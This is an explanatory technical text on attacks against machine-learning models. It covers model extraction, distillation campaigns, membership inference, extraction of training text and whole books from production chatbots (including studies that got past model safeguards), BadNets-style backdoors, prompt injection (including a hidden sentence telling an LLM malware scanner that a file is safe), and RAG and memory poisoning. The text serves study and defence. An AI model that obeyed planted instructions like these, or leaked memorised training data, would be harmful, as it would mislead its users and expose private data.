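An attacker may want the model's parameters, a copy that gives the same outputs (fidelity), or a copy that does the same job equally well (accuracy). Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define the last two roughly like this:

fidelity = the share of inputs x for which copy(x) = victim(x)

accuracy = the share of inputs x for which copy(x) = y

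where y is the correct label for x. The two conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. Suppose a malware detector classifies 950 of 1,000 test files correctly. Copy A agrees with it on every file, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy 95%. Copy B gets the same 950 files right and also corrects 20 of the victim's 50 mistakes. Its accuracy is 97%, but its fidelity is only 98%. A competitor who wants a product to sell would prefer B. Someone who wants to get malware past the original would prefer A, which has all the same blind spots. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

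An attacker can't recover the exact parameters of most neural networks from outputs alone, because many different sets of parameters produce identical outputs. In a common type of network, for example, doubling every weight leading into a unit and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. At best, the attacker can get a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output as the original for every possible input.

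Accuracy is the easiest aim. The attacker collects unlabelled data, has the victim model label it and trains a copy on the result. Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to copy a classifier trained on 1 billion private ones. High fidelity is harder to achieve this way, because two models trained on the same data usually make somewhat different mistakes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy agreed with the victim on at most 93.4% of inputs, even though the attacker had all the victim's training data and settings.

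If an owner suspects a rival of copying its malware detector, high agreement between the two detectors is weak evidence, because two detectors that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of files even if they were developed independently. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. If the errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong on only two or three files in 1,000, so 40 shared mistakes in 1,000 files would need explaining. The explanation might still be innocent, for example if both companies trained on the same public malware collection.

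### Solving for the parameters

For simple models, an attacker can skip training and calculate the parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to logistic regression, one of the most popular kinds of classifier. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends queries to a service.) A logistic model with two features returns a probability p that satisfies

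ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is called the log-odds. The right side is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Anyone who sees p can compute the log-odds, so every query yields one linear equation in the unknown parameters:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score p | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
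| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2, so w₂ = −1 |

Researchers have recovered a whole model with three queries. A model with d features takes d + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average in their experiments and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, that would have cost less than ten cents. They also trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's live service and copied them for between 3 and 15 cents each.

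The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many features it uses, not on how much data its owner collected. If a company spent years assembling records and hoped to recover the cost by charging per query, its first customer could copy the model.

The approach also works on small neural networks, though less neatly. Copying one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, after which the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. The approach doesn't scale to today's language models, which have far more parameters and a more complicated structure.

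### What hiding the scores achieves

The obvious defence is to reveal less. Rounding the three scores to two decimal places gives 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12, and the same calculation then yields a constant of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and −1.00, so the copy barely changes. Rounding to one decimal place yields −0.85, 1.69 and −1.35, and that copy misclassifies some inputs near the decision boundary. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models with several categories, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far more efficient than working from labels alone.

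If the service returns only labels, the three queries produce "no", "yes" and "no", which fit infinitely many models. The attacker has to search for the points where the answer changes. Between (0, 0) and (1, 0), it changes at (0.5, 0). Each query can halve the remaining interval, so ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth. A second search, between (1, 0) and (0, 1), finds (⅔, ⅓). Those two points determine the boundary, so the attack takes 23 queries instead of three. The attacker still cannot tell from the labels how steeply the score rises, because weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of −2 would produce the same labels.

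On realistic two-category models, this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as before. Google charged a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so hiding the scores raised the cost of a copy from a few cents to about a dollar. Models with several categories took 26,000 queries on average, or $13. Small neural networks took 108,200, or $54, and the copies still disagreed with the originals on a little under 1% of test inputs. Hiding scores may therefore not raise the cost of copying a simple model enough to deter an attacker.

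### A copy as preparation for evasion

A second reason for a security company to worry about copying is that an attacker who has the model's parameters can plan an evasion without sending the victim any more queries. In the example above, the model flags the input (1, 0) with a score of 0.73. The attacker can work out from the recovered weights that lowering x₁ below 0.5, or raising x₂ above 1, would get the input past the model. The victim's log would contain three ordinary queries, followed by one file that passed.

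A transfer attack can work with an imperfect copy of the target model. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which substitutes that agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs were good enough for such attacks. An owner who finds signs of copying in a detector's query log should therefore check which files the detector has passed since.

### Part of a production language model

In 2024 researchers recovered exact information about the inside of commercial language models for the first time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, began with a model's last layer. A language model reads a prompt, works out an internal list of h numbers, and then turns this list into scores for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The number h is the model's width, typically a few thousand. The vocabulary is much larger, about 100,000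 tokens for GPT-4. In symbols,

z = W × g(p)

where g(p) is the internal list for the prompt p, W is the table of parameters in the last layer, and z is the list of scores.

Suppose the model's width is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens. Each response is a list of five scores, made by adding some amount of the first column of the output matrix W to some amount of the second. Given two responses that aren't multiples of each other, any third is a mixture of them. Someone who sees only the outputs can therefore find the width by counting how many responses they collect before every new one is a mixture of the earlier ones. On an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047. The same calculation recovers W, except for a mixing of its columns that can't be determined from the outputs.

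No commercial service displayed the full list of scores. But OpenAI and Google reported probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the rest. For under $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do it.

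OpenAI had approved the work in advance. Both companies then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Those changes had a drawback for customers, some of whom used the score adjustment to keep a model's output in a required format.

The practical harm was small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since examined the next layer down, where outputs can reveal a narrow bottleneck, but this is still far from a working copy. The attack was nonetheless a pure case of model extraction, because it recovered real parameters through queries alone.

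### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), usually to make the student accurate at selected skills, such as programming. This recovers none of the teacher's parameters, but it may cost the teacher's owner a great deal. Most distillation isn't an attack. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, so Lawfare is too quick to treat "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms.

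On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also say the companies got round regional bans through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

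The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, an interested party. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. iTnews' *Anthropic alleges Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Google reported a much smaller campaign of about 100,000 queries against Gemini.

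These numbers are a better measure of the effort behind copying than of what the developer lost. DeepSeek's total was the smallest of the four Anthropic reported, but some of its queries had Claude grade answers, and grades can directly guide a student model's training. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes an academic project that needed only about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to build 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

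China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide. The spokesperson added that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively, and that some American user agreements contain unfair terms, including broad geographical restrictions. China's position may be a little softer in private. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials said at talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

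The two governments disagree more about what to call Chinese developers' distillation of American models than about whether it happens. Reuters found the practice described openly in Chinese papers and patents. However, some details of the advisory look unreliable. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 appeared. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

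### When distillation is an attack

The training computation is the same whoever does it. What varies is whether the teacher's owner agreed, and how the developer got access:

| Case | Owner's permission | Reasonable description |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory distils its own model | Its own to give | Ordinary practice |
| A developer distils an openly published model under a licence that allows it | Given | Ordinary practice |
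| A customer with an honest account trains a competing model, which the terms forbid | Access allowed, this use refused | Breach of terms |
| A company uses false identities and proxies to get round a ban | Access refused | Attack |

Confidentiality is about authorised access. A customer who signs up honestly and then misuses the model's answers was entitled to receive them, so the provider's complaint is breach of contract. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their outputs to build competing models. A company that invents thousands of identities has got around the restriction on access, so there is a stronger case for calling its copying a breach of confidentiality, especially if it extracts something the provider deliberately withholds. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces,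 the working that a model produces before it answers.

This test also helps with the charge of double standards. An American company that distils an openly published Chinese model within its licence belongs in the second row of the table. Pointing to such a company therefore doesn't answer an accusation about fraudulent accounts, though it is a fair objection to calling all distillation an attack. The agencies blur this distinction themselves, since their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download.

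A weakness of the test is that the provider writes the terms. It can make an ordinary practice a breach by adding a clause, or make an honest customer's access unauthorised by closing a region. Whether its restrictions are fair is a separate question, and the American laboratories are not well placed to criticise others on it. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, 2026). Anthropic argues fair use in its defence.

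### Defences, and what they cost honest users

Limits on how many queries one account can make work badly against both small and large copying attempts. Copying a simple logistic model takes only a few dozen queries, and a large campaign can spread its queries across many accounts. If the Alibaba accounts were all active throughout the six weeks that Anthropic describes, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could easily exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop the programmer. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many times anyone could adjust the scores for the same prompt, but to enforce this across accounts, a provider would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

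Output restriction means returning less information, for example by rounding scores. Honest users may need the information it removes. A security team can't set its own alarm threshold if the detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless", and a customer who can't see a model's reasoning has a harder time checking its answer.

The agencies go further and advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can also limit the depth of reasoning or route suspects to weaker models without telling them. These measures make the copied model worse, and secrecy keeps the operators from adapting. But mistakes are likely because, as with rare malware, honest cases far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which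 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, whose owners would be paying full price for deliberately worse answers without knowing it. Secretly degrading answers seems defensible only with much stronger evidence than a single detector can give.

Watermarking can provide evidence of copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to mark, say, half of all words as favoured at each point in a text, and makes the model choose them slightly more often. In 10,000 words of ordinary text, about 5,000 would be favoured, give or take 50. A watermarked text of the same length might contain 5,500, far more than chance would explain. Another model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up a weaker version of the same bias, which the provider can look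 for in a larger sample of that model's output.

Watermarking slightly distorts the wording that honest users receive, and it suits computer code poorly because there is often only one correct next token. A copier can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the text. A positive result also doesn't identify who sent the queries, since a developer may have unknowingly collected watermarked text from the open web.

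Detecting coordinated accounts suits the known campaigns best, because their individual queries often look innocent. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The agencies also advise watching for accounts that run day and night, or that reach maximum usage as soon as they open. A university department that shares a payment card and runs experiments overnight could match several of these signs. One proxy network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so blocking the network would also have cut off those customers.

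Providers have responded by checking identities more strictly. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes, though easy access was meant to help these users. One company's checks may also move the problem to another. *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, published by The Information, reports that Chinese developers have been turning to Gemini since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. This would catch more distributed campaigns, but it would also pass information about wrongly suspected customers to every participating company.

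## Recognising leaks of training data

An attacker may query a model to obtain its training data, such as patients' records or private emails, rather than to copy the model. Like copying, this does not change the model's accuracy or detection rate. To identify a leak, an analyst has to show that the model's answers reveal more about the training data than chance or the attacker's own question could explain.

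### What "extraction" can mean

Researchers use "extraction" for taking a model, its training data or its hidden instructions, and Vassilev and colleagues cover all three under one heading for generative systems. The three differ in what the attacker obtains. In model extraction, the attacker obtains the parameters or a working copy of the model. In training-data extraction, the attacker obtains examples that the developers used in training. In prompt extraction, the attacker obtains text that the operator placed in the model's input, such as the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

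The output alone may not show where a secret came from. Suppose a support chatbot reveals a customer's address. The model may have memorised it in training, or the chatbot may have just read it in a connected file. An analyst can test this by asking the model the same question in a new session with no system prompt and no files. If the address appears again, it is almost certainly in the model's parameters, and removing access to the file won't stop the leak. If it doesn't appear, the file is the more likely source, though a single attempt is weak evidence because a model's outputs vary.

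### Four attacks on training data

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | The content of training examples, from the model's own output | A chatbot prints a stranger's email signature |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | A named person took part in a study of a rare disease |
| Property inference | A fact about the training data as a whole | The share of a hospital's patients who have a certain condition |
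| Reconstruction | One person's record, calculated from statistics, outputs or parameters | An employee's salary |

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and learns only whether it was in the model's training data. That can still be harmful. For example, if a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone whose record was used presumably has the disease.

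Property inference can help an intruder without revealing anything about an individual. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, mention a classifier, trained on logs from bitcoin-mining machines, that could reveal whether those machines had patches for Spectre and a related processor flaw.

Reconstruction is older than modern machine learning and doesn't require a model. If ten engineers earn £50,000 on average, and the average falls to £48,000 when one resigns, that engineer earned £68,000 (500,000 − 432,000). Attackers can do similar calculations with a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered training examples from a neural network this way. They distinguish this from model inversion, which produces a typical member of a category, such as a plausible face, rather than an actual record.

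### How memorisation leaks

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its parameters store that piece in some form, and the piece is extracted when the model reproduces it in its output. A model can therefore have memorised a document that nobody has managed to extract.

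Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on each training example. The model can handle an example that resembles thousands of others with a general pattern, but it may reduce its error on an unusual one more by storing something specific to it. In both cases, the model tends to be more confident about examples it has seen than about similar ones it hasn't.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to its probability, so it can reproduce a passage when it is highly confident of every token. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99 given the ones before it, the model produces the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If each has a probability of 0.5, which is still high for ordinary prose, the model produces the passage less than once in a million billion attempts. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation,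 though a match of a few words may be chance.

### Testing for membership

The simplest membership test computes the model's loss on a record as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the loss is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. Those pictures were easy, and the classifier would have recognised them even without training on them. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), most tests that ignore the difficulty of each record share this fault.

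The likelihood-ratio test takes difficulty into account. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the record in question and some without, and notes how confident each is about the record. This produces two bell curves. The attacker then computes

Λ = (likelihood of the target's score if it trained on the record) / (likelihood of the score if it didn't)

and guesses "member" if Λ is large enough. Suppose the confidence scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every case:

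| Record | Average score without it | Average score with it | Target model's score | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The target's higher confidence about the ordinary record is almost no evidence of membership, because models not trained on that record are about as confident. The unusual record's score is 20 times as likely if the target trained on it than if it did not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, no test finds more members at the same false positive rate than one based on this likelihood ratio, provided the two curves are right. The attacker has to estimate the curves by training shadow models, which takes a lot of computation.

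### Why averages mislead

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both are right 50.05% of the time on average, but only the first threatens privacy.

Base rates also matter. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 took part in a medical study. A test with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 400 participants and 9,900 other people, so nearly all its positive results would be wrong. A test with rates of 5% and 0.01% would flag 50 participants and about ten others. The second test is far more dangerous, even though on an equal mix of participants and non-participants it would be right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 65% for the first.

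Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. By this measure, the simple loss test found no members, and their likelihood-ratio test found ten times as many as earlier methods. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) applies the same standard to privacy audits, where a false positive means wrongly accusing a developer of using a record. It reports a further improvement of more than 25% in the true positive rate.

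### Do the tests work on language models?

Researchers still dispute the question in the title of *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Part of the difficulty is finding text that was certainly not in the training data. Text written after training ended is a convenient choice, but it is all newer than the training data. A test could therefore succeed by detecting new names, events and phrases, and so measure the difference between two datasets instead of membership.

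Researchers can check a membership test by comparing it with a rule that doesn't use the model, such as guessing "non-member" whenever a text mentions a recent event. If the rule does as well as the test, the test's score is not evidence of what the model memorised. A fairer experiment is to train a model on a random half of one collection of documents and use the other half as non-members. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because they don't control its training.

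Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained their own models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, so they knew which texts were in each model's training data. The likelihood-ratio test could succeed, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Earlier studies had often used tests that needed less computation because they did without shadow models, but the success of those tests had proved close to arbitrary.

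So membership leaves a trace in language models that is fairly weak on average, and a near-perfect score on a commercial model is a reason to suspect that the non-members were poorly chosen. Because AUC is an average, an attack with a low AUC could still identify a few documents confidently. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and bigger models tend to memorise more.

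### Extracting text from ChatGPT

Extraction provides more direct evidence, since the training text itself appears in the model's output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) counted an extraction as successful if the model produced at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 37 words, that also occurred in known web data. Nasr and colleagues chose this length by comparing the web data with news articles written after it was collected. Excluding direct quotations, no overlap exceeded 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

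Researchers first tested open models whose training data was public. Each model generated a billion tokens in response to random snippets of Wikipedia, and roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the output was memorised. They also counted distinct memorised passages, because a model that repeats one licence notice a thousand times has a high rate of memorised output but reveals very little. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and nearly three million distinct passages.

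The researchers found a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo, stop behaving like a chatbot. The prompt raised the memorised share of its output about 150-fold from 0.02%, a rate that had at first made it look much safer. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it.

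These figures probably understate the leak. An automatic search of nine terabytes of web data identified 70 of 494 outputs as memorised, but the researchers found 150 when they searched the web by hand. Their estimate that ChatGPT had memorised about a gigabyte of text is much less certain, because it depends on ChatGPT behaving like a smaller open model under further querying.

The attack was specific to that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing, but their lesson for testing is still useful. When they gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages it was known to have memorised, it completed them exactly only 3.5% of the time, so an auditor who relied on that check would have missed most of the memorisation.

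### Recovering whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers first had to get round the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

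They measured

near-verbatim recall = (words in long matching passages) / (words in the book)

and counted only passages of at least 100 matching words, in the book's order, with small gaps allowed. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
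| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

As a negative control, the researchers tested the four models on a novel published after their training had ended. None of them could continue even its opening, as expected if the other results came from memory.

The book in the table is an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 older books, most of them chosen because an open model had memorised them heavily, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the book. The table can't be used to rank the models because their settings differed. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter but produced more of the book when the researchers restarted at each chapter, so a refusal doesn't show that the text is absent from the model.

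Copying a published novel harms the copyright owner but reveals no secret. Researchers use famous books partly because they can check the results. Private text can leak by the same mechanism, as the personal details extracted from ChatGPT show. However, a document that appears once in the training data is much harder to recover than a bestseller widely quoted online.

### How much of a match counts?

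A more recent claim to have recovered training data is weaker than it looks. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial models to turn plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books, generated 100 versions of each passage, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Their measure counts any run of five or more words that matches the book anywhere.

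Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that this measure is invalid. Its five-word threshold is far below the usual 50 tokens. The summaries were about half as long as the passages and kept the same order of events, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the words in the prompt. The researchers removed only phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt. Cooper also points out that they did not repeat the procedure on books published after training, which would have shown how high the measure would be without memorisation.

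Liu and colleagues report a chance level of 11.1%, the average share of a book covered by text that the models wrote for an unrelated book. Coverage in the main experiments was 35% to 49%. But this baseline doesn't test for leaks through the summaries, since a summary of one book gives no information about the wording of another. In another control, a model fine-tuned only on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

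Their breakdown by length is more informative. When they fine-tuned models on one novelist and tested them on others, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6%, or roughly 3% of a typical book, were in runs of 50 or more. In one model's output, however, runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain. Fine-tuning can evidently bring out much memorised text from some popular books, but the headline figure is a poor measure of how much. This matters outside research because prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases have asked Cooper about citing the paper.

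### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. Suppose a developer could train on two datasets that are identical except for one record. For every possible outcome, the guarantee is

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where ε is the privacy parameter, smaller being stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If the outcome is "the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data", the probability on the left is the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate. So for any membership test whatever,

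true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Over 100%, so no guarantee |

A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the bound limits an attack only if the attack's false positive rate is below about 1 in 330 million. The data may still be much safer than this suggests, because the bound describes the worst case.

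To see how much a model leaks in practice, an auditor can plant made-up records, called canaries, in the training data and test whether the trained model reveals them. If a test finds 2% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln(0.02/0.001), or about 3, ignoring δ. A developer's promise of ε = 1 would then be wrong.

The protection comes from random noise, which reduces accuracy. With ε = 1, a hospital can publish a count of patients by adding noise that is typically about 1 in size, but with ε = 0.1 the noise is about 10, which would obscure a true count of 12. When training a neural network, developers limit each example's influence on the parameters and add noise at every step. This tends to reduce accuracy most on rare cases, which the model could have handled better by memorising them. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers often choose large values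 of ε to limit the loss of accuracy.

Differential privacy protects only individual training records. It offers no guarantee against model extraction. Studies have also found it ineffective against property inference, because a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a condition, hardly depends on any one patient's record.

### What deduplication adds

The guarantee covers one record, but the same text may appear in several, and for k copies ε becomes kε. With ε = 1 and five copies, the limit on the true positive rate in the example rises from 0.27% to about 15%. Removing duplicates before training brings the guarantee closer to what people expect of it and removes a main cause of memorisation, since models memorise repeated text more readily.

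Deduplicating the training data does not by itself stop a model from leaking memorised text. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia, an open model, each trained both with and without duplicates. The deduplicated versions produced slightly more memorised text, 0.58% of output against 0.45% for the smaller size and 0.60% against 0.55% for the larger. One possible reason is that the same length of training covers a smaller dataset more times, so removing copies doesn't necessarily reduce how often the model is trained on each text.

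## Classifying attacks that fit more than one class

An attack that makes a chatbot leak a file it has just read, rather than its training data, isn't poisoning, evasion or extraction in the usual sense. Several other attacks fit either none of these classes or two of them.

### Backdoors

NIST's taxonomy treats backdoors as attacks that need control of both training data and live inputs, and an early experiment shows why. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, checks it on private test images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. Playing the dishonest trainer, they taught a network to classify American road signs. They added copies of some training pictures with a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, on the sign and a wrong label attached. They then compared its accuracy with that of an honestly trained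 network:

| | Signs without the square | Signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained network | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Backdoored network | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The square alone lowers the accuracy of the network without the backdoor by 8 points, and the backdoor alone lowers accuracy by 3.6, but the two together do far more damage. The attacker needs access to training to plant the backdoor, and access to the sign to put a square on it. The customer's test images contain no yellow squares, so they would not reveal the backdoor. In a narrower version of the attack, accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one point, but the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

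The attacker may need little control over the input. If the trigger is a common name, the attacker can wait for someone to type it.

A backdoor is best classified as poisoning because the flaw is in the model. The trigger is best recorded as the way the flaw is activated. Retraining may not remove the flaw. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of a backdoored network to read Swedish traffic signs, it was 74.9% accurate on signs without the trigger but 61.6% on signs with it.

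### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect prompt injection a third party plants text in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim.

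Planting an instruction in a paragraph that the model reads resembles evasion, because the attack arrives at deployment and works through the input. But researchers usually measure evasion by how far an attacker has to move an input from an original with a known correct answer. A planted paragraph has no such original, and it may be long and readable, so a limit like the 8/255 used for pixel changes doesn't apply. Counting how often the model carries out the planted instruction makes more sense.

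Prompt injection can violate more than one security property. Researchers have used planted text to make models misreport a source (integrity), stop using a search tool (availability) and send a user's private data to an outside address (confidentiality).

The boundary between prompt injection and evasion is not sharp. Attackers can find some effective prompts by following gradients, as they do with images. Prompt injection can also have the same result as evasion. For example, a malware author might hide a sentence in a file telling an LLM-based scanner that the file is safe, and the scanner might then pass it. The mechanism is prompt injection and the effect is evasion. Both are worth recording, because training the scanner to withstand small changes to files would probably not help it ignore the sentence.

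### Poisoned documents and memory

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's input, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who gets a document into the collection can change the answers to chosen questions. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which one document was enough.

Researchers call this "knowledge base poisoning", although it doesn't change the model's parameters. NIST's taxonomy classes it as indirect prompt injection, which correctly places the attack at deployment. That name fits less well if the document contains no instruction, only a false statement such as the wrong telephone number for a bank, because the model is then working as intended with false information.

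An analyst can remove the document and repeat the question several times in new sessions. If the wrong answer disappears, the model probably doesn't need retraining. The attack still resembles poisoning in other ways, since it persists after the attacker leaves and affects every user whose question retrieves the document.

Some agents also have a memory, made up of notes that they save in one session and read in later ones. An instruction planted in a web page can get into these notes and take effect weeks later, after the page is gone. By the reasoning used for documents, this is an attack on a resource at deployment. The attack becomes poisoning in the strict sense if a developer later trains a model on the notes. The 2025 taxonomy mentions memory only as a feature of some agents and has no separate class for attacks on it, while the 2026 draft has a separate index of attacks on agents.

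### Energy-latency attacks

A language model uses more computation when it generates more text. Suppose a service can generate 1,000,000 tokens a minute and an ordinary answer takes 500, so it can serve 2,000 requests a minute. An attacker whose requests each produce 50,000 tokens can use up that capacity with 20 requests a minute.

All 20 answers may be correct, so this is an attack on availability, not evasion. Unlike in an ordinary flood of traffic, the number of requests looks normal. A limit on requests would miss the attack, so the operator has to measure the time, energy or tokens that each request uses.

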